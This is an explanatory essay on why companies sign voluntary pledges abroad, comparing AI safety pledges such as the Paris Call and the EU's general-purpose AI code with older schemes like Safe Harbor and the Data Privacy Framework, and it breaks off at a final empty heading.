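# Why large foreign firms sign voluntary pledges in jurisdictions they could ignore

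## What counts as a voluntary pledge abroad, and when could a firm really ignore it?

Governments and international bodies regularly invite companies to sign public promises that no law requires, on pollution, privacy, working conditions and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Many signatories are based in another country. In November 2026, for example, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting at which three large American firms, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support outside evaluation, and build ways of shutting a model down. It sets no penalty for breaking these commitments and no date for keeping them. Scott (2026) wrote in *Government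 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it was "not yet clear how these commitments will be enforced". The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary took part in the discussions, and neither did Google or Meta, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. No French or European rule attaches a consequence to their absence, so it is not obvious what the three American signatories stood to gain.

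Here, a voluntary pledge means any public text of commitments that no law obliges a firm to sign. A law may still cover the same conduct, and a firm that signs and then breaks its word may face legal trouble. Whether a firm could really ignore a pledge depends partly on the kind of text it is. Titles are a poor guide to that, since sponsors use "code", "call", "accord", "principles" and "framework" more or less interchangeably.

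The host jurisdiction is the country or bloc, other than the firm's own, that sponsors the pledge. The home government is the government of the country where the firm has its headquarters. Both terms are relative to the firm. Mistral, a French AI company, also signed the Paris Call, but France is its home. Cohere is Canadian, and Canada's government signed alongside it. The American firms signed a foreign text that their own government had not signed. By the same definitions, the accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 was a domestic pledge for the American companies among them (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). Some sponsors are not countries. The United Nations, for instance, can be the host, but it cannot close a market or pass a statute, so any pressure it puts on a firm has to come through others.

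### How easily a firm can ignore a pledge

A useful way to classify a pledge is by what happens to a firm that refuses it. A firm that refuses to sign the Paris Call faces no legal consequences, and the French state's power over it does not change. Classifying the Call as a pledge that firms could ignore still takes some judgement, because its signatories also agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", which a nervous company could read as a warning of law to come. But the text names no bill that a signature might prevent.

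Other pledges are one way of complying with a law that binds the firm whether it signs or not. The EU's AI Act places duties on every company that puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots) on the European market. In July 2025 the EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI code) to help companies meet those duties. The European Commission calls the code a "voluntary tool" (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that declines it must show by other means that it obeys the Act, and must report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules. The Commission expects the company to explain why those measures are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. With signatories,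 the Commission focuses on whether they are following the code.

Signatories may withdraw from the code at any time, but the Act would still apply to them, as it does to companies that never signed. The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing the Act's duties on these models with fines. A company can therefore ignore the code, but it can ignore the Act only by keeping its models out of Europe.

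A government may also announce a law and then offer a pledge before the law takes effect. The clearest example is the 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran in the 1990s. Companies that joined promised to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, point out that the EPA had already announced plans to regulate most of those chemicals under the Clean Air Act before the launch. Members could make the cuts in their own way and at their own pace, and the agency gave them public recognition and technical help. This was a domestic pledge for American firms, but the mechanism does not depend on where a firm is based. A company that stayed out faced no immediate penalty, but it risked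 a poor turnout bringing the binding rules sooner. It could also hope that its rivals would sign and make its own participation unnecessary.

The remaining possibility is that joining gives the firm access to something it wants. European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the EU, and the EU-US Data Privacy Framework gives American companies a recognised route. A company publicly declares that it will follow a set of privacy principles, and the US Commerce Department adds it to a list, where it must renew its place every year. The department's notice in the Federal Register, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), gives 4,575 respondents and an average of 40 minutes per submission. Joining is voluntary, but it brings a greater burden than the paperwork, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can then pursue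 a member that breaks the principles under the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The arrangement is unusual because the home government keeps the list while the benefit lies abroad. A company outside the framework can still transfer data under contract terms that the European Commission has approved, but this takes more legal work.

A firm can fully ignore a pledge only if, like the Paris Call, it has no existing law behind it, no law expected to follow it and no legal obligations attached to signing. Whether a firm can ignore other pledges depends on its business as well as the text. A company with no European customers can ignore the GPAI code as freely as the Paris Call, and one that handles no European data does not need the Data Privacy Framework. Timing matters too. A company considering the GPAI code in July 2025 was more than a year away from any fine, but it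 would have no such grace period if it were deciding today.

### Four older programmes outside AI

AI pledges are only a few years old, so most evidence about what signatories do in the long run comes from environmental, sustainability and privacy programmes, four of which recur in the research.

ISO 14001 is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for environmental management. A facility that adopts it must identify its environmental impacts, set goals for reducing them, check its progress and correct shortfalls. The facility can hire a registered outside auditor to certify that it does so. The standard covers the management system and does not set pollution limits.

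The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, is a set of ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins when its chief executive commits to them in a letter to the UN Secretary-General. It must then publicly report its progress each year, and the Compact's office can expel it for failing to do so.

Investors such as pension funds and asset managers sign the Principles for Responsible Investment, which date from 2006. They promise to take account of environmental, social and governance issues when they choose and oversee investments, and to report on how they do it.

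The Data Privacy Framework is the third EU-US data transfer scheme. The EU's highest court struck down the first two, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because it found that they protected Europeans' data too weakly. Firms already certified under Privacy Shield could wait until their renewal date to certify under the new scheme, according to BBB National Programs' *Data Privacy Framework (DPF) Principles*.

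### Four motives and a piece of accounting

Four motives could lead a firm to sign a pledge abroad. Market access means being able to sell in the host jurisdiction, or to sell there with less cost and legal risk. Regulatory shaping means trying to influence the content of the host's rules or how officials interpret them. Pre-emption means trying to make a stricter binding law less likely, later or weaker. Reputational signalling means trying to persuade customers, investors, staff or officials that the firm is trustworthy.

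These can be set against the costs in a simple rule. A firm signs when

M + I + A + R > K + L + H

On the left, M is the gain from market access, I the gain from influence over rules, A the gain from law avoided or softened, and R the gain in reputation. On the right, K is the cost of keeping the pledge, L is the legal exposure that a public promise creates, and H is any penalty from the home government. All of these are expected values, so if a threatened law would cost a company $100 million, and signing the pledge lowers the chance of that law by one percentage point, then A is $1 million. Hardly anyone, probably including the firms, could estimate the other terms with such confidence, but the rule is still useful because it identifies which gains and costs to examine.

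It shows that an ignorable pledge needs very little on the left if there is very little on the right. The Paris Call comes close to this. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets outsiders test its models may have nothing new to do. L is probably small too, though it need not be zero. The ban on deceptive practices that the FTC applies to the Data Privacy Framework is general, so in principle a company could violate it by signing a foreign declaration and then flouting the declaration.

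Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox", in which the programmes with the greatest benefits attract the fewest members because governments attach demanding entry conditions to generous rewards. The EPA's Performance Track programme gave members looser hazardous-waste rules and a low priority for routine inspections, but at its peak in 2008 only about 575 of the hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities were members. The 33/50 programme was easy to join and drew more than 1,200 companies. When the EPA tried to continue it with stricter entry conditions, the effort failed.

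Coglianese and Nash list a reason for joining that the four motives leave out, managers' belief in the cause. In the accounting, this mostly shows up as a low K, because managers who would have done the work anyway give up little by promising it.

A firm's choice is between signing and refusing, and refusing can hurt it once rivals have signed. Press reports on the Paris Call named Google and Meta as absent. A firm that expects little credit for signing may still sign to avoid such reports, so R has to include the embarrassment that signing avoids.

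### Signing and doing

K depends on how much of the pledge a firm means to keep. Researchers call implementation symbolic when a firm adopts a pledge only on paper, and substantive when it changes daily practice to meet it. Most cases probably lie between the two. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, studied companies in China that held ISO certificates and found that they chose their level of compliance strategically, based on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected. An outsider could not have told from the certificate alone how fully a company complied.

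If signatories do behave better than other firms, the pledge may have changed them, which is a treatment effect. Or firms that already behaved better may have chosen to sign, which is a selection effect. The two are easy to confuse.

Many employers run wellness programmes with health checks and fitness classes, and employees who join tend to be healthier than those who do not. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, set up such a programme at the University of Illinois and randomly invited 3,300 of the 4,834 employees who enrolled in the study. Even before the programme began, the invited employees who went on to take part spent about $1,384 a year less on medical care than those who did not, and they were more likely to use the campus gym. When the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, they found no significant effect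 on medical spending or gym visits, in the first year or over 30 months, though the programme did lead more people to have a health screening. When they compared joiners with non-joiners in the same data, they found the kind of savings that earlier studies had credited to wellness programmes. Nearly all of that apparent benefit came from differences between the employees who chose to join and those who did not.

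Nobody assigns pledges to companies at random, so researchers have to rely on weaker comparisons. Coglianese and Nash add that governments seldom measure performance before a programme starts or have matching data on companies outside it. The firms that join are not necessarily the better performers. In the environmental programmes Coglianese and Nash reviewed, they tended to be larger and to release more toxic chemicals than the firms that stayed out.

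### Why stated motives are weak evidence

Most firms will say why they sign if asked, but their answers are informative mainly when they are unflattering, because the explanation is part of the signal. A company that signs to impress its investors will say it cares about safety, and so will a company that does care. A company that hopes to delay a law has good reason to keep that motive quiet.

A company's conduct can reveal motives it does not state publicly. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators relaxed their scrutiny of companies in the 33/50 programme, and that the prospect of this reward had drawn companies in, though the EPA had never explicitly offered it. But the same conduct often fits several motives. Companies that join voluntary programmes tend to spend more on advertising, which suggests a concern for reputation, and to face heavier regulation, which suggests a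 wish for relief from it. Both explanations could apply to a large chemical company with a household brand. Decades of study have not settled such questions. *Constructing the License to Operate*, a 2006 working paper by Howard-Grenville and colleagues, repeated the verdict that scholars "still know little" about why individual companies go beyond what environmental law requires.

Which pledges a firm signs, or which parts of one, can be more informative than a single signature. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed the safety and security chapter of the GPAI code but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, although the Act's duties on both subjects apply to it anyway. It presumably thought the safety commitments were easier to keep or more useful to make.

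## Which AI firms have signed foreign pledges, and which have refused?

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have backed all five main pledges that hosts outside the United States have offered AI developers since 2024. Meta openly refused one of them, the GPAI code, and xAI signed only part of it. In most other cases where a company has not signed, it is simply missing from the list, and outsiders cannot tell whether it declined, was still deciding or was never invited.

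The five foreign pledges are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024), the GPAI code (July 2025), the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (February 2026), the Paris Call (November 2026) and the Dumfries House Principles (December 2026). The White House accord of September 2026 is excluded because it was a domestic pledge for the American firms.

### What signatories promise

The Seoul commitments, made at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea, cover frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Each signatory promises to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess its models' risks, and to define which severe risks it would consider intolerable. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, signatories also promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below certain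 thresholds. Taken literally, this is the most demanding sentence in any of the five texts, since it could stop a company from building its main product, but each company decides how demanding the promise is by setting its own thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says the commitments are meant to encourage companies to find their own red lines and plan what to do if they cross them.

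The GPAI code is much more specific, and it is the only one of the five directly backed by a law. Its transparency chapter asks a company to document its model on a standard form, and its copyright chapter asks for a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter sets out practices for managing the risks of the most advanced models, so it matters to only a few companies. To sign, a company emails a form to the European Commission, and it can sign some chapters without the others.

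Under the two New Delhi commitments from India's AI Impact Summit, companies agree to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to test those systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Indian government calls the first commitment "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage". Its stated aim is to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" (quoted in Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of this kind before the summit, so the first commitment meant continuing work they already did.

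Neither commitment covers dangerous capabilities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, complained to Nolan that delegates' corridor discussions of child safety, national security and loss of control never reached the official outcome. Developers would also have had the most to give up on those subjects.

Besides its promises on disclosure, outside evaluation and shutdown, the Paris Call commits signatories to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. They also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Read strictly, this binds them to standards that many countries have yet to write, and it requires nothing of them in a country that never writes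 any.

The wording is more hedged where it concerns a company's own work. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders little access today could continue to do so without clearly breaking its word. In the version that the Government of the Netherlands published, developers "commit" to disclose known risks and to install shutdown mechanisms that also work during training and internal use, but they only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards and only "recognize" the importance of continuous risk management inside the company. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc pointed out that it has no shared risk limits. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it also doesn't require each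 company to set its own limits.

The Dumfries House Principles are the most general of the five. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together American and European leaders, then ran a series of confidential discussions and published ten principles on 4 December. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the principles hold that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", that humans must always control it, and that it should serve the environment and expand fulfilling work. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Developers are unlikely to disagree publicly with any of the principles, and it would be hard to prove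 that a developer had broken them.

### Who is on the lists

Hosts vary in how carefully they record who has signed. The European Commission keeps a public list for the GPAI code, and the UK government keeps one for Seoul. Only second-hand lists exist for New Delhi. *The Big Picture*, a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven companies, seven foreign and four Indian. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine, leaving out Amazon and Cohere, though its list may not be intended as complete.

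Governments that signed the Paris declaration have published different lists of its signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments, four civil society groups and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch government's version, published the next day, lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements, which explains the additions but not the omission. Sakana AI may have withdrawn, or an official may have confused it with the Japanese government, since Japan appeared on the list when the company disappeared. Nobody has published an explanation. The Dutch text and the host's own version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and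 security* (2026), also include "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, while the Canadian text does not.

There is no public list of signatures for the Dumfries House principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, and adds that it is unclear how binding the principles are. Ditchley's own announcement does not use the word "signatories" and refers instead to participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies who contributed to the principles. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) similarly describes the guidelines as "developed with" the companies. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with national governments, said that the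 company welcomed them. Helping to write a text and welcoming it is weaker than signing it, so it is safer to call these firms supporters than signatories.

The record below covers fourteen developers. "Home" marks a pledge the firm's own country or bloc sponsored, and every other signature is foreign. "Absent" means the published list does not include the firm. "Not named" means no complete list is public, so the firm may have taken part.

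| Developer (headquarters) | Seoul, 2024 | GPAI code, 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 | Paris Call, Nov 2026 | Dumfries House, Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Supporter |
| Microsoft (US) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Supporter |
| OpenAI (US) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Supporter |
| Google (US) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent | Supporter |
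| Amazon (US) | Signed | Signed | On one list of two | Absent | Supporter |
| Meta (US) | Signed | Refused | Signed | Absent | Not named |
| xAI (US) | Signed | Safety chapter only | Not named | Absent | Not named |
| Cohere (Canada) | Signed | Signed | On one list of two | Signed | Not named |
| Mistral (France) | Signed | Signed (home) | Not named | Signed (home) | Not named |
| Zhipu (China) | Signed | Absent | Not named | Absent | Not named |
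| MiniMax (China) | Joined by Feb 2025 | Absent | Not named | Absent | Not named |
| Naver (South Korea) | Signed (home) | Absent | Not named | Absent | Not named |
| Sarvam AI (India) | Absent | Absent | Signed (home) | Absent | Not named |
| Sakana AI (Japan) | Absent | Absent | Not named | On some lists | Not named |

Google counts as foreign in Britain because its headquarters are in California, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is in London. Its support for the Dumfries House Principles is therefore a little less surprising than Nvidia's.

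The list of signatories to the EU's general-purpose AI code has also changed since Kroet reported the first count in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* in August 2025. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code and noted xAI separately. Some early signatories may have withdrawn after deciding that they were not providers of general-purpose models, but the Commission does not give a reason. All the large developers that signed at the start are still listed.

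### One refusal, one partial signature and several silences

Meta explained why it would not sign the GPAI code before the deadline for existing providers. Kroet reported the company's complaints that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code would hold back innovation. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

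These reasons are less informative because Google said something very similar and then signed. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote that the final code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that the company remained concerned that the Act and the code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". Google and Meta probably differed less in their views of European regulation than in what each stood to gain or lose by signing, which neither has published.

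Meta refused to sign one EU code under the AI Act, but it signed pledges in Seoul and New Delhi, and in 2026 it signed another code under the same Act, on labelling AI-generated content. Its refusal therefore looks like an objection to that one text rather than to pledges in general.

xAI objected to part of the same code and said so. In a post on its owner's social network, X, in July 2025, the company said that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter, but that other parts of the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. A company that only wanted to be seen on the list could have signed everything, and one that disliked European rules in general could have signed nothing.

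When the Seoul commitments appeared, Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign, and the Carnegie Endowment called the absence of the others conspicuous. The UK government updated its list of signatories in February 2025, and MLex noted a significant increase in Chinese names. MiniMax, whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, was one of the additions. However, none of the major Chinese developers, including Zhipu and MiniMax, is on the list of signatories to the GPAI code.

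Neither company is known to have given a public explanation. They may earn too little in Europe to gain much from an easier relationship with European regulators. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and the AI Act relaxes some duties for free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. Another possibility is that the companies were comfortable writing their own safety frameworks, as the Seoul text allowed, but not answering to a foreign regulator about them. The explanation cannot be that Chinese companies are unwilling to sign any EU code, because Lenovo, the computer maker, signed the one on labelling.

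Google is the other odd case. The Paris Call appeared without Google's name, but 25 days later Google executives supported the Dumfries House Principles, which overlap with the Call on human control and transparency. Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, spoke in favour of keeping humans in control of the technology when the principles came out. Google has given no known reason for not signing the Paris Call. Amazon has the same record as Google on these five pledges, with slight doubt about New Delhi, but its absence from Paris attracted less notice.

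One possible explanation is that companies committed to more in Paris than in Britain. In Paris, they agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, comply with standards under the oversight of national authorities, and work towards systems for reporting incidents. In Britain, they supported general principles, which a legal department could approve much more quickly. But the Paris text is heavily hedged, and Google had already accepted the far more detailed GPAI code, so the stronger commitments alone are not a very satisfying explanation. Google may have disliked the wording, objected to something about the process, or not finished its internal review by 9 November.

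### Broad and narrow signing

The EU's code on labelling AI-generated content has far more signatories than any of the five pledges. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, before the AI Act's labelling duties took effect on 2 August. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for companies that provide generative AI systems. Lufthansa, Getty Images and the jeweller Bulgari signed a second section, for organisations that use such systems. About half of the signatories are small or new companies.

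That is roughly nine times as many signatories as the GPAI code has, but very few companies build general-purpose models, whereas any company that publishes AI-generated images or text might have a use for the labelling code. The GPAI code may well have signatures from a larger share of the organisations it could apply to. Comparing only the large AI developers is more useful, because the same companies were eligible for both codes. The main difference among them is that Meta signed one and refused the other.

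The codes' subject matter might explain that difference. Their legal arrangement can't, since both help companies show that they obey duties in the same Act. A company can often meet the labelling duty by adding a mark to its system's output. The GPAI code goes further, covering how a company documents its model, handles copyright and, for the most advanced models, tests for dangerous capabilities and secures its systems. A company with a reason to resist outside scrutiny of its development would find the GPAI code harder to accept.

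Texts that let companies decide the details also seem to attract a wider range of signatories. The Seoul commitments started with sixteen, from North America, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China, and are the only one of the five pledges with known Chinese signatories. The promise to stop development is strict on paper, but each company decides when it applies. Meta and most of the other large American developers signed the New Delhi commitments, which contain promises about usage data and languages. The GPAI code sets many of the details in advance, and it is the only one of the five that a large developer has publicly refused to sign.

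Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI have not signed the Paris Call, although it is hedged, has no penalties and is easier to satisfy than the GPAI code, so lenient terms alone do not explain which companies sign. One difference between Paris and New Delhi is the position of the American government. It endorsed the New Delhi summit's general declaration, which Nolan describes as non-binding, and at least five large American companies signed the accompanying commitments. At Paris, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed without their government, so its absence may not have influenced the other companies either.

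Companies also had more time to consider the GPAI code than the Paris list. The code followed a long drafting process and had a published deadline for companies with models already on the market, so signatories had months to read it. The Paris list came out on the day of a meeting, and its organisers kept it open for additions. Five pledges are too few to show which of at least five possible explanations matters most, but this one can be tested. If Google and Amazon sign over the next few months, slow internal approval would become the most likely reason for their initial absence. If neither signs while governments continue to join, the companies probably decided against it.

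## Do firms sign to gain or keep access to a market?

Market access explains some signatures well. An American company that handles European customers' data has an obvious reason to join the Data Privacy Framework, and one that sells AI models in Europe has a reason to sign the GPAI code. In both cases the reason comes from a binding European law, which the pledge makes easier to comply with. Most AI pledges are not tied to such a law.

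### How a large market exports its rules

A company that sells in many countries can make a separate version of its product for each set of rules, or make one version that meets the strictest rules and sell it everywhere. Suppose a second version would cost $30 million a year to maintain, while selling the strict version everywhere would cost $20 million a year in lost sales and extra work. The company would save $10 million a year by following the strict rules even where no law requires it to.

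Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, calls this the Brussels effect when the strict rules come from the European Union. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) build on Bradford's work to identify five conditions that make it more likely. The market has to be large and served by multinational companies, or they would leave. Its rules have to be stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respects, or companies would have nothing to change. Its regulators need the expertise to write workable rules and enforce them. Demand has to be fairly inelastic, so that customers keep buying when compliance makes a product somewhat more expensive or worse. Finally, running two versions side by side has to be expensive.

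David Vogel's book *Trading Up* (1995), which is usually credited with the related phrase "California effect", describes a different process, in which companies already facing strict rules in one place have a reason to lobby for similar rules elsewhere. As Frankenreiter points out in *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, Vogel did not argue that California's emission standards led car makers to redesign the cars they sold in other states. A company already under strict rules might support a foreign pledge because it wants its rivals to bear the same costs, but its aim would then be to influence rules, not to enter a market.

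Frankenreiter also tested the cost argument, using Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Google and Facebook had announced new privacy policies for customers everywhere, and many commentators took this as proof that online companies find it too expensive to treat Europeans differently. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 696 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019 and compared the terms for Americans with those for Europeans. Many American services changed their policies, but only a small minority adopted GDPR-level practices worldwide. Most gave Europeans more protection than Americans.

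Running two versions was probably cheap for these companies, because a website can apply different terms to visitors from different places, while giving up data about Americans was probably expensive. Frankenreiter concludes that the few companies that did apply European standards everywhere mostly did so for reasons other than the cost of separate versions. Privacy policies only show what companies say they do, so the study cannot rule out that some companies wrote separate terms but treated everyone alike.

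Before the AI Act was final, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected companies to offer some EU-compliant AI products worldwide, especially among the systems that the draft Act classed as "high-risk", which the Commission estimated at 5 to 15 percent of the European AI market. They thought this likely for medical devices, some worker-management software and some legal technology, but less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. The draft did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk, but Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that developers might comply anyway so that products built on the models would meet European requirements from the start.

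The final Act does cover those models, and the cost of running two versions depends on the duty. A developer chooses its training data before it has a model to sell, so respecting European copyright rules only in Europe could mean training a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung call a split at that stage "early forking". A label on an AI-generated image is added at the end, and a company could switch it on only for European users. The copyright and safety duties should therefore spread further than the labelling duty. Frankenreiter's result is a reason for caution about this prediction, because many experts also expected the cost of separate versions to decide how far privacy rules would spread.

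The Brussels effect works through companies obeying a law and doesn't require them to sign anything. It matters for pledges mainly because it lowers K, the cost of keeping them. A developer that already documents and tests its one global model to satisfy the AI Act can promise other governments similar documentation and testing at little extra cost.

### Privacy promises in exchange for data

The Data Privacy Framework and its two predecessors let American companies receive Europeans' data if they promise to protect it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles*, "effective compliance is compulsory" for companies that join.

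To be eligible, a company must fall under the authority of the FTC or of the Department of Transportation, which polices airlines and ticket agents. It writes a privacy policy that follows the framework's principles. Among other things, it must tell people what data it collects and why, let them refuse to have it shared or used for a materially different purpose, keep it secure, and let them see and correct it. It also chooses an independent body to hear complaints free of charge, either a private organisation or a panel of European data protection authorities. The panel is compulsory for data about employees.

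The company then submits its application and draft policy to the Commerce Department. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), the first official review of the framework, describes what happens next. One staff member handles the application throughout, checks the policy and confirms with the complaints body that the company has registered there. The department then tells the company that it may publish the policy, and adds the company to the public list once the policy is online. From that date, Europeans can send it data under the scheme. The department sends reminders a month, two weeks and one day before each annual renewal. A company that lets its membership lapse comes off the list, but it must still protect, return or delete the data it received as a member.

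Someone with a complaint takes it first to the company, which has 45 days to answer, then to the independent body, and as a last resort to binding arbitration. Very few complaints reach the FTC. BBB National Programs, one of the private complaints bodies, received 87 complaints from Europeans in the framework's first year. Only two were eligible, and it closed both because the complainants stopped replying. Enforcement therefore depends on officials looking for problems themselves.

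### What auditors found

Under Safe Harbor, the first scheme, officials did not look very hard. Galexia, an Australian consultancy, examined every entry on the Commerce Department's list on 17 October 2008. Galexia's *The US Safe Harbor* (2008) reports that only 348 of 1,597 entries met even the most basic requirements. The consultancy struck off the rest in stages:

| Reason for striking off entries | Removed | Left |
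|---|---|---|
| Duplicates and a test file | 19 | 1,578 |
| Collected no European data | 7 | 1,571 |
| Membership had lapsed | 462 | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy unreachable, or no mention of Safe Harbor in it | 184 | 925 |
| Policy did not identify a complaints body | 279 | 646 |
| Chose a complaints body with high fees | 107 | 539 |
| Relied on a private privacy scheme that had closed or that they did not belong to | 34 | 505 |
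| No privacy policy openly available online | 151 | 354 |
| Unauthorised seal, or claim of official certification | 6 | 348 |

Some of these tests were stricter than others. Galexia removed 107 companies because the arbitration services they chose to handle complaints charged up to $1,200 an hour, and 151 more because they kept their policies behind a password or gave them out only on request. Without these two tests, at most 606 companies would have passed, or 55 percent of current members instead of 31 percent. But Galexia checked only one of Safe Harbor's seven principles, the one on enforcement and complaints, so even the 348 companies that passed may have broken the others. It also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

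False claims became more common over the next five years. Chris Connolly, who wrote the Galexia study, told the European Parliament in October 2013 that there were 208 false claims in 2008 (two more than in the original study), 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013, or about one in every seven claims of membership (Connolly 2013, *EU/US Safe Harbor*). Members' paperwork had meanwhile improved. More than 90 percent had a public privacy policy and more than 80 percent gave basic information about Safe Harbor, though over 30 percent still did not name a complaints body.

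In *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2016), two law students read each of 249 website privacy policies from seven markets, mostly collected in 2013, and recorded which terms they contained. The 47 policies that claimed to follow Safe Harbor met an average of 30 percent of the 19 Safe Harbor requirements tracked, and the best met 58 percent. Policies that made no such claim averaged 18 percent. The difference is about two requirements, and the study does not show whether joining caused it or whether slightly more careful companies joined. Some companies may also have protected data better than their policies suggest, but Safe Harbor required companies to put many of these terms in the policy, so omitting them was itself a breach.

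Cloud-computing companies were the most likely to claim membership, with about half of the 19 in Marotta-Wurgler's sample doing so, against 15 percent of dating sites and none of the adult sites. Connolly found that cloud providers in the scheme complied quite well and that no major one had made a false claim. One would expect this if market access drives both joining and compliance. A cloud provider's customers are often businesses that would themselves break European law if they sent data to a company with no valid legal basis for receiving it, so they have a reason to check, which users of dating sites rarely have.

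### How much risk a false claim carried

The FTC brought its first six cases over Safe Harbor membership in 2009. All six companies had been members and had let their certification lapse without changing their privacy policies, according to the law firm Foley's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*. Any of them could have avoided the complaint by renewing on time or editing a web page. Galexia had identified more than 200 false claims the year before, so the six cases equaled roughly 3 percent of that number. Connolly complained that the six were small companies, that larger ones had done the same, and that the FTC imposed no actual sanctions.

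Marotta-Wurgler reports that the FTC had brought 39 actions over Safe Harbor by 2016. Most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements. Under Privacy Shield, Safe Harbor's successor, four companies settled over false claims of membership in September 2018 (Willkie's *False Privacy Shield Framework certification claims settled* (2018)), and five more settled a year later (PubKGroup's *FTC Settles Enforcement Actions Relating to Privacy Shield Certifications* (2019)).

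A false claim of membership is easy to prove, because an official need only compare a company's website with the list of members. Checking whether a member really limits how it uses European data takes an investigation. The easiest course for a company that joined only for market access was therefore to stay on the list and do little else. Being listed gave it that access (M), while the legal risk of breaking the promise (L) stayed small.

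Officials now check more before they list a company. In the Data Privacy Framework's first year, the Commerce Department rejected 33 applications and listed more than 2,800 companies. But it monitored members mainly through ad hoc web searches and media checks, and it reported that it had found no compliance problems and referred no one to the FTC. The European Commission asked the department to step up its checks. By October 2024 the FTC had issued no decisions under the framework, though it was investigating several members. Because monitoring was so limited, the lack of reported violations is weak evidence that members complied.

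### The framework's legal status in 2026

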